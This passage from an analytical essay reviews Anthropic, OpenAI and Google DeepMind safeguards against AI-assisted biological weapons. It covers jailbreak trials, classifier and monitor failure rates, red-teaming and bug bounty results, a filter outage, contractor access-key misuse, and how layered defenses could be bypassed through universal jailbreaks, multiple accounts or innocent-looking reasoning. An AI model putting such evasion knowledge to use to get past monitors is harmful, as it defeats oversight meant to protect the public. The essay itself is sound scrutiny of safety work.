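An appendix to the safeguards report describes the only test of whether a successful jailbreak would help a beginner. Anthropic recruited 24 people with a background in science or engineering but none in biology, and gave them up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight also had a helpful-only model, and eight had a guarded model and a tool that applied a jailbreak written by an expert red-teamer. Biosecurity specialists then graded the plans.

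The helpful-only group did significantly better than the other two groups. Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between the jailbreak group and the group with internet search alone, and concluded that this jailbreak greatly degraded the model.

Eight people per group is very few for the second finding. If individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of σ × √(2/8), or σ/2. By convention, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, which requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. Here that is a very large effect of 1.4 standard deviations, or slightly more with the correction for small samples. If the jailbreak had helped by half a standard deviation, which would matter a good deal for a weapon, the trial would have missed it roughly five times in six.

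The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that the jailbreak was useless. The comparison between the unguarded and jailbroken models is more informative. A trial this small detects only large effects, and it did detect the unguarded model's advantage, so the jailbreak probably made the model much less useful.

Technical problems at the start led Anthropic to give the jailbreak group three days instead of the planned two. The extra day should have helped the group, which makes its poor results more convincing, although the problems may also have cost it time and patience. Anthropic confirmed that the group could get virology answers out of the tool, and warned against assuming that other jailbreaks do as much damage.

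### From the tests to "enough"

The policy requires protections that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. To say that its tests show this, Anthropic had to decide what "robust" means. It considered setting a number but decided against it because, it said, nobody can yet quantify the risk of AI-assisted weapons from real-world statistics. It settled on a qualitative reading that requires identifying the most likely ways AI could help someone get such a weapon and putting significant obstacles in their way.

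Anthropic acknowledges that someone could read the policy more strictly, as a duty to guard against every path or to stop the likely ones completely. It replies that the policy calls for monitoring and rapid fixes, which would be pointless if nothing were supposed to get through. This is a good reply to the demand for perfection, but it does less to justify the looser reading, because a standard could be stricter than "significant obstacles" without requiring perfection. A company that picks its own reading after building its protections will also be tempted to pick one it can meet.

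With that settled, the argument runs as follows:

1. An attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months.
2. The attacker wants one of the weapons that the classifiers cover.
3. The likeliest way to get that much help is a highly effective universal jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search.
4. Such jailbreaks will rarely be available, because they are hard to find and Anthropic will notice and fix them.
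5. Every other route is unlikely.

Besides the test results, Anthropic gives two reasons for the fourth step. It suggests that few people will look for a way around the safeguards, because the classifiers block only a narrow range of topics and researchers with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption. It also expects the system to get harder to break with each fix.

The fifth step covers the other six of the seven threat variants. Nine months later, Anthropic reassessed them in its *Risk Report* (2026), the first in a new series on the dangers of all its models, and changed some of its judgements.

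| Route to the model's help | Anthropic in May 2025 | Anthropic in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A publicly known universal jailbreak | Likeliest route; available one day in five to ten, or less | None known since May 2025 |
| 2. Finding one's own jailbreak | Unlikely | "Plausible", but red-teaming finds few, and most seem to degrade the model |
| 3. Obtaining a private one, for example on the black market | Unlikely | Unlikely |
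| 4. Abusing a trusted user's exemption | Unlikely | Unlikely, "though not implausible" |
| 5. Stealing the weights | Very challenging for the "vast majority" of attackers | Very challenging for the "majority" |
| 6. Using weights that someone else stole and shared | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 7. Asking questions that look harmless | Unlikely | Unlikely (now number 8) |

The new number 7 is blacked out. For most of these routes, Anthropic offers reasoning but no test. The last route is a partial exception, though the evidence is mixed. Anthropic says it designed the classifiers to stop people from assembling dangerous help out of innocent questions, but more than a third of the WMDP items got through in its own tests. Those items are proxies, so this result does not prove that the route works.

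### One day in five to ten

Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would generally be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less", but did not show how it arrived at this estimate. That is at most 36 to 73 days a year, or about seven to fifteen public jailbreaks if each took five days to fix.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a number, since a number can turn out to be wrong. In doing so, it also conceded that public failures of its main safeguard are routine. Someone working for three months could expect the model to be open for nine to eighteen days, and an attacker can easily ask several dozen questions in one day.

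If jailbreaks leave the model open one day in seven, the argument holds only if a beginner needs help throughout the project, because he would then be without it most of the time. If he could save up his questions and ask them all when a jailbreak appears, intermittent access would serve him nearly as well as constant access. The argument therefore depends most on the first premise, the one for which Anthropic has only expert opinion.

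Anthropic's second argument is that jailbreaks make the model less capable. The trial with novices supports this for one jailbreak. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) later measured the effect of two others on Claude Opus 4, using difficult multiple-choice science questions where guessing would score 25%. The model scored 74.2% without a jailbreak, 32.3% with one of them and 49% with the other. The researchers concluded that attackers could probably find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

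### Stronger classifiers

The same paper, published by Anthropic staff in January 2026, contains the best public evidence on how the classifiers developed. The researchers counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The previous generation of classifiers, which guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, had 13 in about 695,000 queries. Four of the 13 answered all eight questions, and the people who found those four reported taking 27 hours on average, about half the average in the public challenge. The two averages come from different questions and different ways of counting hours, but the drop fits Anthropic's warning that smaller classifiers might be easier to beat.

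The newest system evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. It selects exchanges for closer review with a check on the model's internal activity that takes very little computing power. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, which did not work on all eight questions. The system uses 3.5% of the computing power that the previous generation needed, and it flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

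The evidence for lower cost is clearer than the evidence for stronger protection. At the old failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and would have produced one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The improvement over the intermediate versions could easily be due to chance. According to a footnote, no bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for one of those versions, but expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bug bounty that finds no universal jailbreak therefore doesn't show that none exists.

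### The first check on the estimate

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic revisited the estimate of one day in five to ten, which so far looks too pessimistic. Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025. The firms it pays to watch criminal forums had not found one in private channels either, though Anthropic notes that they may not have got into the right ones.

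Anthropic had expected to fix jailbreaks quickly, but those reported privately, through the bounty or by outside red-teamers, "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It did not say how long, and it was still working on the most recent one. Its earlier estimate relied on fast fixes. If fixes were slow, a public jailbreak would stay open for longer than Anthropic had assumed. No public jailbreak had appeared, so this weakness had not yet mattered.

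In May 2025 Anthropic called offline monitoring an important backstop, but in February 2026 it said it had "de-emphasized" this layer because the results were not actionable enough. Its top bounty rose from $26,000 to $45,000, and an average of more than 100 hackers a month took part in the bounty program. Anthropic also described how it sends identical test prompts to its own service and to the Amazon and Google platforms to check that all three block the same things. It had published little about this in 2025.

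Exemptions from the classifiers had grown. One life sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 people, a few hundred other users had exemptions, and the versions of Claude on the US government's classified networks did not need the classifiers. Anthropic expected to grant more exemptions, and since November 2025 had approved employees of large organisations individually instead of all at once.

Its overall verdict was that the risk from known chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible".

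### What the 2026 policy changed

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in the same month. The announcement lists ASL-3 among the old policy's successes, because the standard had pushed the company to build better classifiers and had proved feasible. Anthropic now puts its evidence about safeguards in Risk Reports, which cover all its models at once and which it expects to publish every three to six months. It still publishes a system card with each model, but these cards mainly report what the model can do.

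The four newest large models at the time, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, all had ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had stopped trying to prove that each one needed them. It applies the protections to any model at least about as capable as Opus 4, and reserves expensive trials with human participants for weaker models that might not need the protections. For Opus 4.6, it reused the trial results from Opus 4. This saves money and errs towards caution, but the public has no new measurement of how much the newer models could help a novice.

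The standard also changed. The new policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Anthropic says it meets this standard, using its 2025 argument with the amendments in the table. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic commits to keeping safeguards "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". The first version is therefore the minimum, but Anthropic's safeguards report had no human red-teaming figures for exactly that version.

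### Eleven months without the filters

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, disclosed a failure in its protections. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the blocking classifiers did not run on any of the platforms where contractors rate and converse with Claude from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations, so the failure left nothing for reviewers to notice.

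Outside vendors had vetted these people. Anthropic wrote that many of the vendors could not have screened out even a novice attacker, and it thought one could probably have been hired.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming and 62 from other use. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk. The search is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic was investigating itself and relied on a model to spot what the filters would have caught.

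In May 2025 Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it expected periods when its output classifiers were down to be rare, and that it would treat them as somewhat like periods with a public jailbreak, but worse. On these platforms, such a period had already begun. None of the seven routes described someone who takes a job with a contractor, and Anthropic now admits that its February report did not consider the platforms. It has revised its February rating from "very low" to "low", a change that ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) called a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that there were other unknown problems of this sort.

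In April 2026, Anthropic learned from a tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it.

Red-teaming the classifiers would not have found either problem, because the 2025 tests measured how hard it was to get past the filter, and these people never encountered the filter.

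### Real attempts and automated attackers

In its safeguards report, Anthropic described the possibility of AI helping someone obtain a CBRN weapon as not yet empirically established. In September 2026 it published a collection of real misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026. WDBO (2026), an American radio station, reported that these include attempts by unnamed people to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. Attempting such research is far from having a weapon, but these cases make it harder to treat the attacker in Anthropic's threat model as hypothetical.

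Finding a jailbreak has also become faster. In a 19 October 2026 update to its roadmap, Anthropic describes an automated red-teaming system that it used to attack three generations of its biological classifiers, with the same eight questions as the bug bounty. The system matched the best human submission in one of the 24 combinations of question and classifier and beat it in the other 23. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

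Anthropic can use this to find and fix weaknesses before others find them, which helps with the slow repairs it reported in February. It may also have advantages that outsiders lack, such as accounts that nobody will ban, and it has not published the details. Still, the second route in the table, in which attackers find their own jailbreak, looked unlikely in 2025 partly because it took skilled people dozens of hours. If attackers can get comparable tools, the time required will no longer offer much protection.

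## What did OpenAI's system cards say about biological and chemical safeguards?

Until July 2025, OpenAI's main argument for releasing a model was that it could not do enough harm to need strong safeguards. So its system cards from the first half of the year covered what the models could do in biology at length, with little about what would prevent misuse.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers a tool that does multi-step web research and writes a cited report. OpenAI rated the tool Medium for chemical and biological threats because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The next rating, High, was for models that could help novices, and OpenAI's framework at the time barred the company from deploying a model that still scored High after mitigations. OpenAI wrote that several biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of High and that it expected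 them to cross that line soon. It listed protections such as filtering training data, filtering inputs and monitoring for CBRN misuse, but gave no figures for how well they stopped biological requests.

OpenAI also published the card late, on 25 February 2025, as it widened access to deep research. Subscribers on its most expensive plan had had access since 2 February. OpenAI wrote that it had done its safety testing before the first launch and used the interval for more. If so, the delay mattered more for readers than for the testing. Still, for those 23 days customers used a model that OpenAI considered close to its danger threshold, and nobody outside could read how the company was protecting it.

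OpenAI released its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on 16 April. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal review panel, concluded that neither model reached High, so the company did not have to write a safeguards report. OpenAI repeated the "on the cusp" warning almost word for word. Versions of the models without safeguards could pull together information on all five stages of making a biological weapon, while the versions meant for release refused every question about operational planning.

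AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a post in a newsletter that assesses AI companies' safety claims, disputes the rating. It says that o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and that OpenAI never explained why such a model would give a novice no meaningful help.

### The first release under High

ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July, was only a little better than o3 at biology. OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements can together take a model over a threshold, so it applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

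The evidence was mixed. Staff at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten questions that require a thorough search of the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. On 15 virology questions that o3 usually failed, it did no better than o3. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version and found it close to expert level on knowledge tasks but weaker at carrying out tasks itself. They also thought the details it got wrong could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

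Fortune quoted an OpenAI employee who said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without these protections. Because of the decision, OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was too weak to pose a serious risk, so it had to show that the safeguards worked.

### Whom OpenAI expected to stop, and from doing what

OpenAI described two routes to severe harm. In the first, which matches its High threshold, a novice uses the model to acquire or create a known biological threat and deploy it. In the second, an expert uses the model to create, modify and deploy a known biological threat.

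To decide what to block, OpenAI and outside biosecurity experts listed the stages by which someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, including dozens of techniques. OpenAI called a step critical if failing at it would badly slow or deter an attacker, it was common to different kinds of attacker, and AI could do much of the work. It concluded from this that an attacker would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months.

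Anthropic had reached the same conclusion two months earlier, also from expert opinion, and neither company published a test of it. The conclusion fits the second route less well than the first, because an expert needs help with fewer steps and can tell when an answer is garbled, so a few good answers might be enough. OpenAI deserves some credit for including experts, but it made no separate argument about how long they would need the model.

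OpenAI then sorted biological content into three categories:

- **Biological weaponization** is help with almost no legitimate use, such as getting around the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all of it.
- **High-risk dual-use biology** is help that would give someone real uplift in designing, modifying, growing, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating agent. Vaccine researchers need this too. The model may discuss it in general terms but must not give detailed, actionable help.
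- **Low-risk dual-use biology** covers explanations and overviews that would not enable anyone to do laboratory work.

All three categories are biological, although the threshold also covers chemistry. OpenAI described no content category or monitor for chemical weapons in this card, and the closest it came to a test was a quiz on abrin, a plant poison. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a review of four developers, concludes in a footnote that OpenAI really means biology when it says "biological and chemical". The model's ordinary refusal training, not the monitor, would presumably handle a question about a nerve agent.

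### How the layers work

The first layer is training the model to follow these categories. If someone asks for a detailed protocol in the middle category, the model should give a safe, high-level answer or decline.

The second layer is a two-stage monitor that runs in real time on all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier first checks whether the content is related to biology. If it is, a reasoning model determines which category the answer falls into, and therefore whether the user may see it. Most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with biology, so the first stage presumably saves a lot of computing power.

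The monitor checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. Checking tool calls matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent could do dangerous work by running software and never describe it in its answer.

OpenAI scans conversations for signs of misuse. Automated systems and human reviewers, including biological threat experts, look for people trying to make a weapon, and OpenAI bans them. In extreme cases, it may tell the police. It says it also works to catch banned users who return with other accounts, but does not describe how.

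A separate team fixes weaknesses after launch. It learns about them from social media, suspicious traffic and a bug bounty. OpenAI selects researchers for the bounty by invitation and application, and they must use a single jailbreak strategy to get through a "ladder" of several steps. The bounty therefore rewards universal jailbreaks, as Anthropic's does.

OpenAI also planned a trusted-access programme that would give vetted customers in areas such as biodefence detailed answers to dual-use questions, while still blocking weaponization. The programme was not ready at launch, so legitimate virologists had no published way to get an exemption from the filters.

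### What the scores measure

OpenAI reported how well the training and the monitor each did on separate test sets. A month later, its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported new training scores for GPT-5 on the same two sets of prompts.

| Layer | Test set | What the score counts | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 (thinking model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Hard prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs | Safe answers | 87.9% | 92.1% |
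| Safety training | Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | Safe answers | 96.9% | 95.7% |
| Topic classifier | A sample representing real traffic | Biology recognised | 96.0% | Not retested |
| Reasoning monitor | Past jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier monitor, and borderline cases | Dangerous content caught | 83.8% | Not retested |

AI Lab Watch correctly gives the agent's rounded scores as 88% and 97% for training and 84% for the monitor. OpenAI's o4-mini, which the company did not treat as High, scored 77.9% and 90.5% on the two training sets, so the agent's training was clearly better.

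About 35% of the items the monitor flagged in its test set were harmless, and about 26% of the items the topic classifier labeled as biology were about something else. OpenAI says it chose to catch more dangerous requests even though this meant blocking some safe uses. The share of false alarms is probably higher in real traffic, because dangerous requests are much rarer there than in the test set.

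The training fails on about 12% of the hardest prompts, and the monitor misses about 16% of dangerous content. If the two fail independently, about 2% of hard requests get a dangerous answer (0.12 × 0.16 ≈ 0.02). But an answer is blocked only if both the topic classifier and the monitor recognise it. Together they catch about 81% of dangerous content (0.96 × 0.84), which raises the share of hard requests that get a dangerous answer to about 2.3%.

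This calculation has two problems. First, the 12% and the 16% come from different test sets. OpenAI deliberately filled the monitor's set with attacks that had worked before, so the monitor may well do better on ordinary dangerous requests. Second, the two layers' failures are probably related, as is usual with stacked safeguards. Here the monitor is itself an AI model applying the same categories. Even if both rates held for one set of requests, the share getting through could be anything from zero, if the monitor caught everything the training missed, to 12%, if it caught none of it. Calculating that share requires the monitor's score on requests that have already got past the model.

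The 2% also applies to a single request, so an attacker who sent 35 would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51). But under OpenAI's threat model, one answer is of little use. Getting 30 would take about 1,500 requests, and the attacker could be caught after any of the 1,470 failures. OpenAI has not published how often a failed request leads to a ban. Even if only one in 50 did, an attacker would have a 37% chance of avoiding a ban through 49 failures and almost no chance through 1,470.

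This is the best argument for the layered design, but it holds only if each request has an independent chance of getting through. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it, which raises the chance of an answer from 2% to nearly 100% and leaves few failed attempts to notice. An attacker can also spread failed attempts over several accounts. Preventing universal jailbreaks has therefore been OpenAI's "core area of focus", but the scores in the table are little evidence of how hard these jailbreaks are to find.

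### Trying to break it

Sixteen red-teamers with biosafety-relevant PhDs tried to find such jailbreaks before launch. They sent OpenAI 179 submissions, 110 of which they considered unsafe. Sixteen submissions exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI says it either fixed each one or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, but does not say how many fell into each group. In the second group, the testers thought they had found something dangerous and the company disagreed.

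FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, spent 40 hours on the agent and found three ways past some of the safeguard layers but none past all of them. It thought the agent was more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. It warned that the system relies heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, which could become a single point of failure. OpenAI says the UK's AI Security Institute began attacking these safeguards in May. The institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI patched them.

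OpenAI also tested its account review on two days of the red-teamers' traffic. The system sent every active red-teamer to human reviewers, who banned them all. This is a good result, but people who ask about biological weapons all day are among the easiest misusers to detect.

The most elaborate test was a trial with novices, most of them contractors with a background in science or engineering other than biology. Each took two 60-minute quizzes about making anthrax or abrin, one using search engines and similar resources and the other using the agent as well. On abrin, people with the agent scored 50.5% and those without it scored 44.7%. On anthrax, people with the agent scored 36.9% and those without it scored 37.8%.

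OpenAI designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, which it called large, although by the usual convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. It then tested whether the effect was bigger than 0.6, got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99, and concluded that the agent did not have a large effect. This is an odd test to use, because failing to show that an effect is large does not show that it is small. Testing the same data in the other direction gives p-values of roughly 0.05 and 0.01, which is decent evidence that the true effects were below 0.6. Smaller effects remain possible, and going by the published margins, the agent's true effect on abrin could be anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15.

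The trial is larger than Anthropic's, which had 24 participants, but everyone in it used only the protected product. Without a group using the helpful-only version, nobody can tell whether the safeguards held novices back or the model had little to offer them in an hour. OpenAI cites this trial as its reason for thinking that users cannot build up dangerous help by asking for slightly more each time over many sessions, but a one-hour quiz cannot test that.

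### OpenAI's case that this was enough

OpenAI claims in the card that, with these safeguards, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". It later accepts that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after launch, but considers that risk sufficiently minimised because such jailbreaks are hard to find, people who look for them may get banned, and the company expects to hear about public ones and fix them. The second statement is the better one to judge the company by. Anthropic makes a similar argument but, unlike OpenAI, gave a number for how often a public jailbreak would be available.

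OpenAI also listed some smaller risks. The most interesting is that dangerous information might briefly appear on the user's screen while the agent works, for example in a summary of its reasoning, even if the monitor then blocks the final answer. OpenAI thinks these fragments would rarely be detailed enough to cause harm, but it published no test of this. Disclosing the weakness was still candid, because doing so could alert attackers who did not know about it.

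OpenAI wrote much less about security. One short paragraph lists access control, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data and monitoring, but does not name the kinds of thief OpenAI expects these to stop. Anthropic named both the attackers it expected its security to withstand and those it did not, and the second list let outsiders argue with its position.

### Two readings of the same card

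In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran welcomed the release on behalf of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. She praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence, publishing a detailed system card, bringing in outside red-teamers and planning to keep monitoring after launch. She compared the three content categories to a traffic light.

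Teran also wrote that OpenAI had focused on detecting prolonged misuse instead of trying to block every dangerous question. This understates what the system does, since the monitor checks each answer as it is produced. Only the account reviews and bans are aimed at persistent misuse.

AI Lab Watch looked at the same evidence and called the training and monitor "moderately robust". Its main worry is that skilled users might be able to keep a jailbreak going. It also doubts that bans will do much, because a banned user can probably use several accounts. Its last objection, which is a strong one, is that OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities testers found but readers can't tell how hard it is to find the next one. A list of fixes shows that the testers were competent, but readers would learn more from a new group of testers attacking the final version and reporting how many hours they needed.

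The newsletter similarly complains that OpenAI reported scores on the capability tests without saying which score would have worried it. For example, the agent did better than a strong PhD-level baseline on one test of hands-on laboratory knowledge and worse than the typical expert on another, but OpenAI set no threshold for either. AI Lab Watch considers OpenAI's security standard so vague that a claim to meet it would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside", and points out that OpenAI did not clearly claim to meet it.

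Teran and AI Lab Watch disagree less than their tone suggests. Teran mostly praises the process, but her open questions include how well the system resists jailbreaks and how fast OpenAI can detect an attacker. AI Lab Watch rated OpenAI's work about as good as that of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and better than anyone else's. It also considers this kind of misuse a smaller danger than stolen weights or models that pursue their own goals. AI Lab Watch has the better case about what readers could verify, because a careful process can still produce a weak filter, and readers can't rule that out from the published scores.

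### GPT-5 and the problem of other people's customers

GPT-5 followed on 7 August. It uses a router to send easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a thinking model. OpenAI treated the thinking model as High, again as a precaution, and ran the monitor on all traffic to that model and its "mini" version. It did not list the fast model or the smallest "nano" model among those covered.

The biggest change was in how OpenAI trained its models. It had previously taught them either to help or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. This is brittle because a user can hide a bad purpose. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to consider whether its own answer would be dangerous, an approach it calls safe completions. For a dual-use question, the model can give a general explanation and leave out the details. GPT-5 gave a higher share of safe answers than the agent on the hardest prompts, but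 its share was about one percentage point lower on more typical ones.

OpenAI did not retest the monitor because it was using the same one. But the monitor classifies the model's output, and a model trained to give partial answers will produce more of the borderline material that is hardest to classify, so the earlier testing offers less reassurance.

GPT-5 was also the first model treated as High that OpenAI sold through its API, which other companies use to build the model into their own products. OpenAI can ban a person from ChatGPT, but an API customer is a developer who may have thousands of users, and OpenAI often cannot tell whether a dangerous request comes from the developer or from one of those users.

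OpenAI introduced a field called the safety identifier, which lets developers mark which user each request comes from. The field is voluntary at first. If OpenAI sees repeated requests for harmful biological information, it will recommend that the developer use the field and may cut off access if the developer declines. With the identifier, OpenAI can hold back an answer until the monitor has approved it, stop one partway through, or ban a single user. It may also require payment or identity details before letting a developer use the model. For customers whose contracts forbid OpenAI to store their data, it checks answers without keeping them.

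Much of this describes what OpenAI "may" do. In its August review, AI Lab Watch wrote that some companies' protections seemed adequate when switched on, but that it was unclear whether they were always on.

OpenAI did more red-teaming this time, and reported it better. Nineteen people with PhDs in biological fields spent about 380 hours over ten days attacking the API. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks, three of which contained specific information that OpenAI thought would be practically useful to someone making a weapon. OpenAI says the monitor would have blocked all three.

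Participants on the platform of Gray Swan, a company that runs open jailbreaking contests, made 28,367 attempts and produced 277 successful reports, just under 1%. OpenAI sorted these reports into six types and examined ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 (97%), and OpenAI attributed the other two to errors in its grading. This result is far better than 84%, and it is the closest available to the missing figure, the monitor's score on answers that have already got past the model. But the 60 examples cover only six techniques, and if testers were mainly trying to beat the model, they may have had little reason to develop attacks that would fool the monitor.

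The UK institute, which had inside information about the monitor, found one jailbreak that evaded every layer of safeguards. OpenAI published the card before it had finished patching the jailbreak. The company argued that anyone developing the attack would have triggered many alerts and been banned. After 80 hours of testing, FAR.AI found a possible way past the monitor, but it made the model's answers much worse.

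OpenAI wrote that it would fix some of the weaknesses FAR.AI had found after launch, and that the section on remaining risks covered the rest. That section has only general headings, such as grey areas in the policy and risks in the API, so a reader can't tell which known weaknesses were still open.

### A model with no safeguards to rely on

On 5 August, two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone could download. As with stolen weights, none of the layers above can protect such models, and OpenAI can't recall them if someone later finds a way to make them dangerous.

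OpenAI therefore had to argue, as it had for earlier models, that gpt-oss was too weak to need safeguards, even in the hands of a skilled attacker. It made this case in a model card and a research paper. To simulate such an attacker, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as good as possible at biology, using tasks related to creating threats and giving the model access to the web. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. The researchers also compared it with open-weight models from other developers and concluded that it might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them.

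OpenAI was right to test its own model by attacking it, because this measures what a misuser could end up with. Using o3 as the benchmark was weaker. OpenAI had described o3 as on the cusp of High, and AI Lab Watch complained that the company had never justified placing it below that threshold. If o3 belonged above it, scoring worse than o3 is much weaker evidence that the model is below High. Comparing the model with other open models also allows risk to rise gradually, which OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline is meant to prevent.

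### Later cards

OpenAI continued to treat its main reasoning models as High in biology and chemistry, including GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December. For the safeguards, it largely referred readers to the GPT-5 card, which had itself reused the monitor's scores from July.

In April 2026, a year after o3's release, OpenAI updated its system card with tests of how much a monitor can learn from a model's written reasoning. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers. When o3 reasoned at length, it followed users' instructions about how to reason only about 1% of the time. This is relevant to FAR.AI's warning about a single point of failure, because someone who tells the model to hide misuse by keeping its reasoning innocent-looking will usually fail. These were general tests on an older model, though,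 and OpenAI did not run them on the biological monitor.

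## What did Google DeepMind's model cards say, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro?

In spring 2025, Google DeepMind ruled out that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. It could not rule this out for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August, but ruled it out for Gemini 3 Pro in November. It never published a figure for how well its safeguards block dangerous requests.

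### Twenty-two days without a card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, claiming that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no model card with it. On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before release and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not yet published a card because the release was "experimental". Google would make the model available in a limited way, collect feedback, and publish a card when it launched the production version, she said. But Google had already opened the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people according to TIME.

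The gap mattered because OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently warned that their models were close to helping people build biological weapons. *Google breaks its promises*, an April commentary in Transformer, asked whether a model that was supposedly better than theirs also increased this risk, and answered that outsiders didn't know.

Google published the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The card was six pages long according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, and eight according to TIME, with only a brief section on safety tests. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, reported that it did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation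 "meager" and suspected that Google had either not finished its safety tests or decided to hold back the results until the full release. Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a more detailed technical report once the final version of the model was out.

Google's statements are consistent with Bankston's first suspicion. The company runs general safety tests, which check a model's behaviour against its content policies, and separate tests for dangerous capabilities under the framework. In its statement of 2 April, it gave only general tests, "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", as examples of what it had done before release. It later wrote that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any threshold. Google may therefore have relied on Gemini 2.0's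 results when it released the new model, and run some of the dangerous-capability tests on the new model afterwards. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, because Google published no dates for those tests.

### What the fuller card added

On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google replaced the short card with a 17-page version that included the dangerous-capability results. It updated the card on 9 May to cover a newer version of the model. Google DeepMind concluded in the May version, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached CBRN Uplift Level 1, the company's first threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

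Google's testers found that the model's technical knowledge was accurate and detailed, and that it might lower barriers at several stages for an attacker with few resources. By pulling scattered procedures together, it gave such a person slightly more help than an ordinary search would. Google placed it below the threshold because it did not "consistently or completely" get anyone through the bottlenecks, the stages at which an attempt is most likely to fail. Google reported only its internal tests for this threshold, although it also used unnamed outside testers. It didn't repeat the CBRN tests on the newer version because the March version had stayed below the alert threshold.

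Google described its safeguards in a single list that includes filtering the training data, several stages of training and fine-tuning, and "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering". These measures support all of Google's content policies, including those against hate speech and bad medical advice, and Google did not say how they apply to weapons. This is consistent with a framework that requires stronger protections only near a threshold, and OpenAI reasoned similarly until July.

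The longer technical report came out in late June, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

### The lawmakers' letter

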